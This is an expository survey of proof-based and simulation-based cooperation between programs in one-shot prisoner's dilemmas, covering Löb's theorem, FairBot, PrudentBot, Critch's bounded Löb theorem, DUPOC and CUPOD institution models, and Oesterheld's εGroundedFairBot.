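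By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true if PA proves it, then PA proves φ. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove □φ → φ for every φ, which is surprising because the formula claims only that a proof of φ in PA would be correct. For example, if φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. If PA proved that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

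To prove Löb's theorem, take a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then φ", which Gödel's methods guarantee exists. Now suppose PA proves ψ. Then PA also proves that ψ is provable, so it proves φ. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption it proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ as well, and φ follows.

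### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as everything PA proves about programs is true.

Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft of 2012 that FairBot cooperates with itself, and LaVictoire and colleagues reproduce the proof with his permission. They also give a version for two FairBots that need not share any code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA proves each of these lines:

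1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

The five lines use only the fact that a proof of mutual cooperation would bring about mutual cooperation. By Löb's theorem, that fact yields such a proof. Both programs find this proof and cooperate. They would deadlock if each had to finish analysing the other's search before completing its own, but the five lines never establish what either search finds.

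The same reasoning can't prove that they both defect, because FairBot defects when there is *no* proof that its opponent cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that it fails to prove something. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would prove PA's own consistency, which PA can't do if it is consistent. The outcome therefore depends on the default action. If two programs instead cooperate unless they find a proof that their opponent will defect, the same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that they defect against each other.

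Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems, as long as those systems share enough logic for the argument. A program on a real computer has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, but the argument still works if the limit is large enough.

Later work found that some programs can cooperate by proof without Löb's theorem. Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives an example in which A cooperates if it proves "if A cooperates, B cooperates", and B cooperates if it proves that A cooperates. If A cooperates, it must have found a proof, which B can verify to prove that A cooperates, so B cooperates too. This reasoning proves the statement A needs, so both cooperate. The construction depends on B being able to prove that A never cooperates for any other reason.

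### From decision theory to PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when defecting would have earned it 3. According to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history of the result, the search for a program without this flaw began as a project in decision theory. In 2012 Patrick LaVictoire, then a mathematics postdoc in Madison, was trying to formalize Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Slepnev found that LaVictoire's candidate, Masquerade, had a fatal flaw connected with Löb's theorem. LaVictoire repaired it by letting the program move between proof systems of different strength, but then found that it failed his own test of optimality.

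Participants at MIRI's April 2013 workshop generalized Masquerade into a wider class of programs, which they called modal agents. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software that determines how any two modal agents play against each other, and Paul Christiano came up with PrudentBot near the end of the workshop. The three released the full paper in January 2014 with Patrick LaVictoire, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. In May, MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) announced that a workshop at AAAI-14, an AI conference, had accepted the shorter version.

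This history partly supports the critics. Researchers introduced settings with several agents to test theories of how one agent should choose, and LaVictoire called the result a "toy universe" for studying such theories. But he also concluded that good communication might allow groups of agents to cooperate without the usual burdens of enforcement and punishment. Agents in such a world would also have a reason to be simple enough for others to verify.

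PrudentBot cooperates with X if it finds both of these proofs, and otherwise defects:

- a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The second check rules out CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. This check needs PA+1 because of opponents like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, but PA can't. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and even against itself. Using a system much stronger than PA+1 for the second check is harmless and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

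### Three matches, level by level

A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about its opponent's behaviour towards it and towards simpler modal agents. Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", and ⊥ for a contradiction, so that ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. The two definitions become:

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))

CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a reformatted copy of itself that behaves in exactly the same way.

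The advantage of modal agents is that we can work out how they play without searching for proofs. Logicians can evaluate formulas like these in a chain of possible worlds, or levels, numbered from 0. At any level, □φ is true if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every □φ is true there, including □⊥. It represents a world in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and so on. In reality all these systems are consistent, so the actual result of a match is the one that holds at every sufficiently high level.

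Löb's theorem is easy to see in the chain. Suppose □φ → φ is true at every level. At level 0, □φ is true, so φ is too. That makes □φ true at level 1, so φ is true there, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level.

DefectBot defects at every level. FairBot cooperates at a level if and only if its opponent cooperates at all lower levels. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at level 0, because there are no lower levels, and defects at every higher level, because DefectBot defects at level 0. The actual result is mutual defection.

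**FairBot against PrudentBot.** At level 0 both programs cooperate, since every proof they look for counts as existing. At level 1 FairBot cooperates because PrudentBot cooperated at level 0, and PrudentBot's first check succeeds because FairBot did too. Its second check requires FairBot to defect against DefectBot at every lower level except level 0, which is excluded because PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent. This check never fails, because FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 upwards, as the first match showed. Both programs therefore cooperate at level 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every higher level. If the second check used PA instead, it would fail from level 1 upwards because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0.

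**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** The first check always succeeds. The second also succeeds at levels 0 and 1, because neither has a lower level that counts, so PrudentBot cooperates at both. From level 2 up, the second check includes level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the check fails and PrudentBot defects.

Here C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with the first-named program's action first:

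| Level | FairBot, DefectBot | FairBot, PrudentBot | PrudentBot, CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 1 | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| 2 and above | D, D | C, C | D, C |

The same method settles the other matches between modal agents, and CliqueBot's follow directly from its definition. The next table gives the payoffs, with the row program's first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
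|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot against these five opponents, and it does better against CooperateBot. FairBot and PrudentBot form a program equilibrium when paired with each other or with themselves, because no program can get a payoff above 2 against an unexploitable opponent. CliqueBot does better than PrudentBot only against copies of itself.

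### Why there is no best program

PrudentBot cannot avoid looking at how its opponent treats a third program. The full paper proves (Theorem 4.10) that any modal agent that consults no third party and provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Such an agent can act only on what is provable about how the opponent behaves towards it. CooperateBot provably cooperates with it, and if PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot will find this proof and cooperate in return. The agent therefore cannot distinguish the two opponents and has to treat them alike.

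The six researchers couldn't find a satisfactory sense in which PrudentBot, or any other program, is the best modal agent. They describe three obstacles, each with an example.

No program can do best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any behaviour. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it rewards programs for being exploitable. More generally, for any two modal agents that ever act differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

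JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot, because it defects while JustBot cooperates. Modal agents respond only to behaviour, and JustBot acts exactly as FairBot does towards every opponent, so no modal agent can distinguish the two or exploit JustBot. The best modal agent could therefore miss gains available to a program that reads its opponent's text.

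WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each number K. Each resembles FairBot but defects at every level up to and including K. After that, it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K onwards. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. WaitFairBot behaves just like DefectBot through level K, so the agent has started to defect by then, and WaitFairBot never begins to cooperate. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, would get the mutual-cooperation payoff of 2 against it. According to MIRI, LaVictoire removed the complete proof from the paper because it was too long.

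The researchers reply that PrudentBot shouldn't expect to meet a TrollBot or a JustBot in practice, and that it may be good enough against the modal agents it is likely to meet. This is plausible, but they acknowledge they don't know how to make the claim precise.

### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

In the table, PrudentBot outscores FairBot only by the extra point it takes from CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues defend taking that point with an example they call facetious. Someone with a cold would prefer to stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put the patient in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't mutate. Technically, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot. Yet nobody would think of going out and infecting friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

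The example shows that an agent needs some way to distinguish opponents that respond to it from those that don't. Otherwise it would make concessions to any object that happened not to harm it. The example is less convincing as a defence of exploiting whoever cooperates unconditionally. A virus has no interests that most people care about, and "cooperating" with it harms the patient's friends. The intuition is much weaker if CooperateBot is a person who trusts everyone. LaVictoire and colleagues answer that if one cared about the other party, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but it makes the virus example unnecessary, because if the payoffs already include everything the agent cares about, 3 is better than 2 by definition.

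The argument also leaves out third parties who can see what PrudentBot would do. One such program cooperates with X if PA proves both that X cooperates with it and that X cooperates with CooperateBot. This program cannot be exploited, and it cooperates with itself and with FairBot, so both get 2 from it. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so it fails the second condition and gets only 1. PrudentBot therefore scores one point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and one point less against each program of the new kind, and which does better depends on which opponent is more common. Refusing to deal with people who cheat the trusting is fairly ordinary behaviour, so this program is harder to dismiss than TrollBot.

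### From these programs to real agents

LaVictoire and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." Their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even the versions with limited proof searches might need impossibly long computations. The researchers think governments and corporations may resemble their programs more than individual people do, but they don't consider it straightforward to apply the results there either. They claim to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

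They hoped to extend the results to agents that reason with probabilities, but this proved difficult at first. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a later post, reports that this form of cooperation was lost when MIRI's research moved from proofs to probabilistic methods, including reflective oracles, and proposes a replacement based on prediction.

The prisoner's dilemma is also an unusually easy case, because mutual cooperation is the obvious result for both players to aim at. According to the full paper, in other games, programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot only replace the original problem with a coordination or bargaining problem, which they don't solve. This can happen with the unequal deals that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Suppose A's program will play its part in the deal that gives A 2.4 and B 1.2, but only if it proves that B's program will too. B's program follows the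 same rule for the reverse deal. Neither finds the proof it needs, so both defect and each get 1, although either deal would have been better for both.

With three players, coalitions can also form. The researchers imagine three agents that can read one another's code and must divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority agrees on the split. Any two can take everything and leave the third with nothing, but the third can always offer one of the two a larger share to change sides. The researchers list this as an open problem.

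## Proof-based cooperation with limited computing power

FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. As LaVictoire and colleagues defined it, it can't run on a real computer because it searches through every possible proof. Against an opponent that always defects, no proof of cooperation exists, so the search never ends and FairBot never reaches the step where it defects. LaVictoire and colleagues could still work out what FairBot would do because they treated it as a mathematical function, not as a procedure that has to finish. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, called this his biggest complaint about their paper in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*.

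The obvious fix is to stop the search at some length and defect if it has found no proof. But Löb's theorem then no longer applies directly, because it requires PA to prove that FairBot will cooperate if *any* proof of its cooperation exists. Suppose FairBot ignores proofs longer than 10^100 characters. PA can prove that FairBot will cooperate if there is a proof within that limit, but a longer proof would not affect what FairBot does. Several people told Critch they expected such programs to cooperate anyway. He writes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he was a little suspicious, since claims are sometimes hard to write up because they are false.

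### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Critch (2016) proved that these people were right. Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019) is the journal version.

He measures the length of a proof by the number of characters it takes to write down. Let □[*n*]φ be the statement that φ has a proof of at most *n* characters. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate with each other", and let *f*(*k*) be an increasing, computable limit that grows faster than the logarithm of *k*. The parametric bounded Löb theorem is then:

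If PA ⊢ (for all *k* > *k*₁, □[*f*(*k*)]*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*)), then for some number *k*₂, PA ⊢ (for all *k* > *k*₂, *p*(*k*)).

The proof follows the original one but keeps track of lengths. It starts from a sentence ψ(*k*) that is equivalent to "if ψ(*k*) has a short enough proof, then *p*(*k*)". Each later step makes the proof longer, and the argument would fail if the total length went over the limit. But PA can prove each step once for all values of *k* by treating *k* as a variable, and applying the step to one value only requires writing that number in. Even a trillion has only 13 digits, so the proofs grow slowly as *k* increases, and for large *k* they fit easily within the limit.

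Two copies of FairBot with limit *k* easily meet the theorem's condition. If there is a proof of at most *k* characters that FairBot cooperates with its copy, FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can prove this for every *k*, so the two programs cooperate once *k* is large enough. Critch says he had asked dozens of mathematicians about this match, and all of them got it wrong at first. In another post, *osgt is weird*, he says such results matter mainly because they show how counterintuitive games between readable programs can be.

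In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) objected that a "large enough" limit might be impossible to reach. PA can't rule out "non-standard" numbers, which are bigger than every ordinary number, and if the threshold were one of these, no real FairBot could reach it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answer this with a version of the theorem in which the threshold is an ordinary number. But their proof shows that a threshold exists without calculating it, so a programmer can't use it to choose a limit.

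### G-fair agents

Critch's second theorem covers programs with different code and different limits. Let *G* be an increasing function. A program A with parameter *k* is G-fair if PA proves that A cooperates whenever some proof of at most *k* + *G*(length of the opponent's code) characters shows that the opponent cooperates with A. The *G* term is included because proofs about longer programs have to be longer.

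By the robust cooperation theorem, if *G* grows fast enough to cover the work of writing and checking these proofs, any two G-fair programs A and B have a threshold *r* such that A with parameter *m* and B with parameter *n* cooperate whenever *m* and *n* both exceed *r*. So two programmers who have never met can each write a G-fair program, choose a large parameter, and get cooperation.

G-fairness specifies when a program must cooperate but not when it must defect, so CooperateBot is G-fair. FairBot avoids exploitation because it also defects when it has no proof that its opponent will cooperate. The theorem does not apply to PrudentBot, which is not G-fair because it defects against CooperateBot even when it can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate.

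### Institutions that inspect each other

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use programs like these as models of human institutions. A company can read another company's bylaws, much as a program can read another's code. By then Critch was at the University of California, Berkeley, as were his co-authors. They compare two rules:

- DUPOC(*k*) defects unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. This is FairBot with a limit.
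- CUPOD(*k*) cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will defect against it.

CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters. CUPOD(10^9) can search proofs of up to about 200,000 pages, so it finds one and defects. DUPOC, like FairBot, cannot be exploited, and CUPOD never exploits an opponent.

Two CUPODs defect against each other if *k* is large, just as the versions without a limit do, even though CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC. If there is a proof of at most *k* characters that CUPOD(*k*) defects against its copy, CUPOD(*k*) finds it and defects, so the parametric theorem applies. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, about 95% wrongly expected both searches to end without a proof and both programs to defect. Most of them thought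 that each program would have to prove that the other proves that it proves, and so on forever, but the self-referring sentence ψ avoids this regress.

CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two institutions with this rule may cooperate for as long as they don't understand each other. If they then show each other how they work, each may be able to predict that the other will defect, and so defect itself. This is counterintuitive, because a rule that cooperates by default seems like it should make cooperation more likely. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions consider moving from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies before they reveal how they work.

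The result fits two states deciding whether to keep to an arms treaty better than it fits a criminal court, so it isn't an argument against the presumption of innocence there. A court judges a past act, which its verdict can't change, while CUPOD assesses a future act by an opponent that is assessing CUPOD in the same way. The result also shows how a bad outcome can come from the agents' situation, since neither copy of CUPOD has a hostile goal and either would have cooperated with a simpler partner. It doesn't explain how institutions come to have one rule or the other.

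Critch and colleagues also imagine a "cooperative affidavit" for two DUPOC-like institutions. Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and then both institutions sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement is not a contract, and nobody enforces it. Each institution reads it, concludes that the other will cooperate, and therefore cooperates. This reasoning is circular, but the theorem shows that some circular reasoning of this kind is valid. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that most of the work is in adopting the right policies and carrying out the inspections.

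Critch and colleagues use a similar point to question the importance of Nash equilibrium in games that people play only once. Players must already understand each other rather well to reach an equilibrium in such a game. The paper suggests that players who can reveal that much about themselves could also change their own rules, reveal those too, and do better than mutual defection. This only helps players who can change their rules in a way that others can verify, as institutions and software sometimes can.

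### Ten open problems

Two of the problems Critch and colleagues pose involve other programs. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The table lists all ten problems and what Duclaux and colleagues found in November 2026, with a dash where they report no answer.

| | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
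| 1 | Can a proof of Löb's theorem refer to itself directly, without the sentence ψ? | – |
| 2 | When does a population containing DUPOCs evolve until every member rewards cooperation that it can easily verify? | – |
| 3 | What happens between DUPOC and CUPOD? | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates |
| 4 | Can two DUPOCs finish their searches and cooperate on an ordinary computer? | – |
| 5 | What happens between CUPOD and CIMCIC? | It depends on unsolved questions about proof length |
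| 6 | What happens between DUPOC and DIMCID? | Both defect |
| 7 | Is there a version of provability logic that tracks the length of every proof? | – |
| 8 | Can the software that settles matches between modal agents also calculate the proof lengths they need? | – |
| 9 | Is there a PrudentBot with limited proof searches? | Yes, but some of its matches depend on an unsolved question |
| 10 | Can a program aim for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and only then take a third, more harmful action? | – |

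The answer to problem 6 also corrected the 2022 paper, which says that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program if its limit is large enough. The mistake is easy to make because CooperateBot never defects. But in logic, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" counts as true whenever "I cooperate" is false, so a proof that DIMCID will defect also proves the conditional that makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID defects. Critch had already got this right in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, about a program with the same rule, and his later mistake is a good reason to have a computer check these arguments.

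### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured the answer to problem 3 but couldn't prove it. Exchanging the letters C and D in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code, which suggests but doesn't prove that the two must take opposite actions. The exchange leaves the proof checker that both programs use unchanged, so a proof about one program may have no counterpart for the other.

Duclaux and colleagues get round this by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of PA and an axiom that one action is the number 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. Exchanging C and D everywhere in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so exchanging them in both players' code reverses what both players do.

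Now suppose DUPOC and CUPOD both cooperated. Swapping the letters turns each program into the other, so the match is the same, but both players would have to defect, which is a contradiction. Mutual defection leads to a contradiction in the same way. So one program cooperates and the other defects. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. This holds for every *k*. Neither program finds the proof it is looking for, so each takes its default action.

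In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and with large limits, a player facing DUPOC gets 2 by using DUPOC and 0 by using CUPOD. A player facing CUPOD gets 3 by using DUPOC and 1 by using CUPOD. A player choosing between these two rules should therefore choose DUPOC, whichever the other player has.

Duclaux and colleagues formalized the whole theory in the proof-checking language Lean 4. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. About 96,000 of the lines prove something Critch had assumed, that the proof system can verify its own proofs without making them much too long. The proven bound is weaker than the one Critch and colleagues assumed in 2022, but it is enough for the theorem.

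They settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on the length of the shortest proof that no proof of up to *n* characters ends in a contradiction, and nobody knows that length. PrudentBot faces the same difficulty because it must prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. If the opponent is DUPOC, that means proving that DUPOC's search would fail, and such a proof may be longer than the search. The original PrudentBot used the stronger system PA+1 for this step, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program with a limit can only raise the limit. Their PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and with itself if the proof fits within the limit, and defects against both if it doesn't. A much higher limit for this one check might solve the problem, but the search would take longer. So far, cooperation between programs with limits is better established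 for FairBot than for PrudentBot.

### When programs know only part of the code

So far each program has read all of its opponent's code, but Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments in which programs know less. They used eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD, and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. A program receives a probability for each of the eight possible opponents. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which is its level of caution. Transparency, from 0 to 1, is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. In simulated populations, programs that score above the average become more common.

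Increasing transparency led to a sudden rise in cooperation. In one series of experiments, programs with similar actions were also hard to tell apart. With caution at 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 every simulated population reached full cooperation. With caution at 0.5, every population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.14. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency, where all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation.

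Transparency helped these populations even though mutual understanding is the problem for two CUPODs. Unlike a fixed pair, the populations can change. CUPOD had disappeared by the end of every run at full transparency, while DUPOC always survived. Transparency therefore helped partly by letting better rules replace worse ones, a benefit that two institutions stuck with CUPOD-like rules would not get.

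The results also depend on which programs take part. With the original eight programs, all of the starting populations reached full cooperation. This fell to 97.5% when Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC and one that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. Their main results assume that the proofs of uncertain length don't fit within the limit. If those proofs do fit, the share for the original eight programs is 95.9%. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so transparency alone doesn't guarantee cooperation.

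### Slow searches, false code and physical acts

The most obvious practical objection is that the searches take far too long. Critch and colleagues' version of DUPOC tries all strings of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^20 strings of length 10, and a useful proof is much longer. Oesterheld thought the computation required might be prohibitive.

Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This is true, but the programmers must then know roughly which proof will be needed, and so know something about each other's programs beforehand. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and freedom to write the programs differently. They conjecture that two DUPOCs with a cleverer search could run on an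 ordinary computer (problem 4). Duclaux and colleagues still call the exhaustive search "computationally impractical", and instead of running the programs, they prove what the programs would do. But AI agents wrote most of those proofs, so finding a long formal proof is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2016. A program that lacks the computing power for a proof search might also gain something from crude checks on its opponent's text, which Daniel Filan calls better than nothing on AXRP.

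A harder problem is that the code a program reads may not be the code its opponent runs, just as a company's staff may ignore its bylaws. Critch and colleagues answer that perfect visibility is a limiting case and that programs can still cooperate under some uncertainty. They define a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. For large limits and *q* of at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, because each fails to cooperate at most 1 − *q* of the time. If *q* is 0.9, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

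This deals with chance but not with deceit, since each program still reads the other's true code, including its random element. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues covers the case where each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. In that case, the only outcomes of program equilibria in which players don't randomize are the equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Proof-based cooperation therefore needs a way to verify that each player is running the code it shows, which Critch's theorems don't provide.

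Critch's theorems are about the value that a piece of code determines. They leave open the physical questions of whether a particular machine actually produces that value and whether anyone then acts on it. The probabilistic version of DUPOC suggests a partial remedy, which is to count mechanical failure as part of the chance that the opponent doesn't cooperate. This requires a trustworthy model of the machine as well as its code. The affidavit goes some way towards providing such a model for institutions, because the inspectors look at staff and culture as well as written rules.

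Finally, few real agents decide by searching for formal proofs. Critch and colleagues argue that the effect depends on more general abilities. An agent must be able to derive beliefs from other beliefs, use a language that can describe programs and its own derivations, and represent the computing resources a derivation uses. They expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities, and Critch suspects that even neural networks could show the same effect. But DUPOC is safe from exploitation only because everything it proves is true. An agent that forms beliefs by learning from examples can be confidently wrong about its opponent, and it may then cooperate with a defector.

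## Cooperation by simulation, and tests with language models

A program can also predict what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code, which requires no proofs. Oesterheld found that a few lines of code are enough to keep two such programs from running each other forever. His paper came from within the suffering-risk community and appeared in a journal in 2019, and CLR hosts it among its own publications.

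Oesterheld calls the program εGroundedFairBot. It follows two rules:

- with a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent;
- otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε set to 0.1. Each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain by cooperating outright, without running the other program. The average chain is therefore 1/0.1 = 10 runs long, counting the outermost one. The chance of more than 50 runs is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the chance that the chain never ends is zero. The innermost run cooperates, and each run above it copies the result of the one below. So the two programs always cooperate with each other, although each does so outright only 10% of the time.

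An opponent that always defects gets 3 in the 10% of games where εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2. An opponent that always cooperates gets 2. One that cooperates with probability *q* gets 1.2 + 0.8*q*, so cooperating more always raises its payoff. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot are therefore a program equilibrium. In general, an opponent that always defects gets 1 + 2ε, so the equilibrium holds as long as ε is at most one half.

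Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. Against a defector it averages 0.9, whereas defecting would earn it 1. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the average to 0.99 but lengthens the average chain to 100 runs. On AXRP, Daniel Filan called the repeated simulation wasteful, since two FairBots need only find one proof. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognize the pattern and skip most of the runs. That would work, but it would bring back some of the code analysis that simulation was supposed to avoid. Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers behind reflective oracles, had earlier sketched a version that removes the chain by querying an oracle for the opponent's probability of cooperating.

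Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, with the innermost run as the first round. He generalizes this into a method for turning strategies for a repeated two-player game into programs for the one-shot game, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how much an opponent can exploit them. The method only covers strategies that respond to the opponent's last move, so it can't handle one that defects forever after a single defection.

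Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, giving up the payoff of 3 it would get by defecting. On AXRP, Oesterheld gives a reason why this may not be a mistake. A sophisticated opponent could choose at random from a list of programs that starts with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later program applies the same test using the program before it. Suppose the opponent picks CooperateBot 10% of the time, the second program 9% of the time, and so on, with each program 10% less likely than the one before. A program that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 in 10% of games but loses 2 in the 9% of games where it cooperates with the second program and that program defects, for an average loss of 0.08 per game. Oesterheld accepts that most CooperateBots in a real tournament are probably just bad entries,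 and that exploiting them would raise a program's payoff.

### More players and other games

With three players, each program would have to run both of the others. If ε is 0.1, each run then starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the runs usually multiply without end. A program could instead simulate one opponent at random, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game where this fails. Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by moving 3 from that player to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, he gets 11, and player 1's punishment only reduces this to 8. If player 3 defects as well, the two punishments together reduce it to 5. So player 1 must know who defected first, and simulating player 2 alone doesn't reveal whether he did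 or was punishing player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shorter versions of the list.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05, so the count is 2. The program first simulates every player's program with the list starting from 0.05, and they all act at once. It then simulates them with the list starting from 0.4, and they can respond to those actions. Finally, it chooses its own action in response to both simulated rounds. All the simulations stop at the same number, so they no longer multiply without end. A simulated program also can't detect that it is in a simulation, because it has no record of whether its list once had more numbers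 at the front. The programs repeat a lot of work, and their average running time can be infinite unless they store earlier results.

With a shared list, such programs can sustain any payoffs the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Copy-matching programs can sustain about the same range of payoffs. But the players have to agree on a source of random numbers and punish anyone who uses a private one. On AXRP, Oesterheld says that the programs still finish if the players choose somewhat different values of ε, although they no longer match a repeated game.

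Without a shared list of random numbers, a program can profit by cheating. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose pirate 1 runs off three quarters of the time. Each of the others simulates him with private random numbers, so each sees a theft three quarters of the time, independently of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond to a theft by hiring a lawyer, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by trying to run off themselves, he still averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 he would get by cooperating, so cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

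This difficulty disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because the punishers then don't need to act at the same moment. The game with player 1's punishments has this form. So does the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. For games in general, Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs based purely on simulation can match Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers, but exactly what such programs can achieve is an open question.

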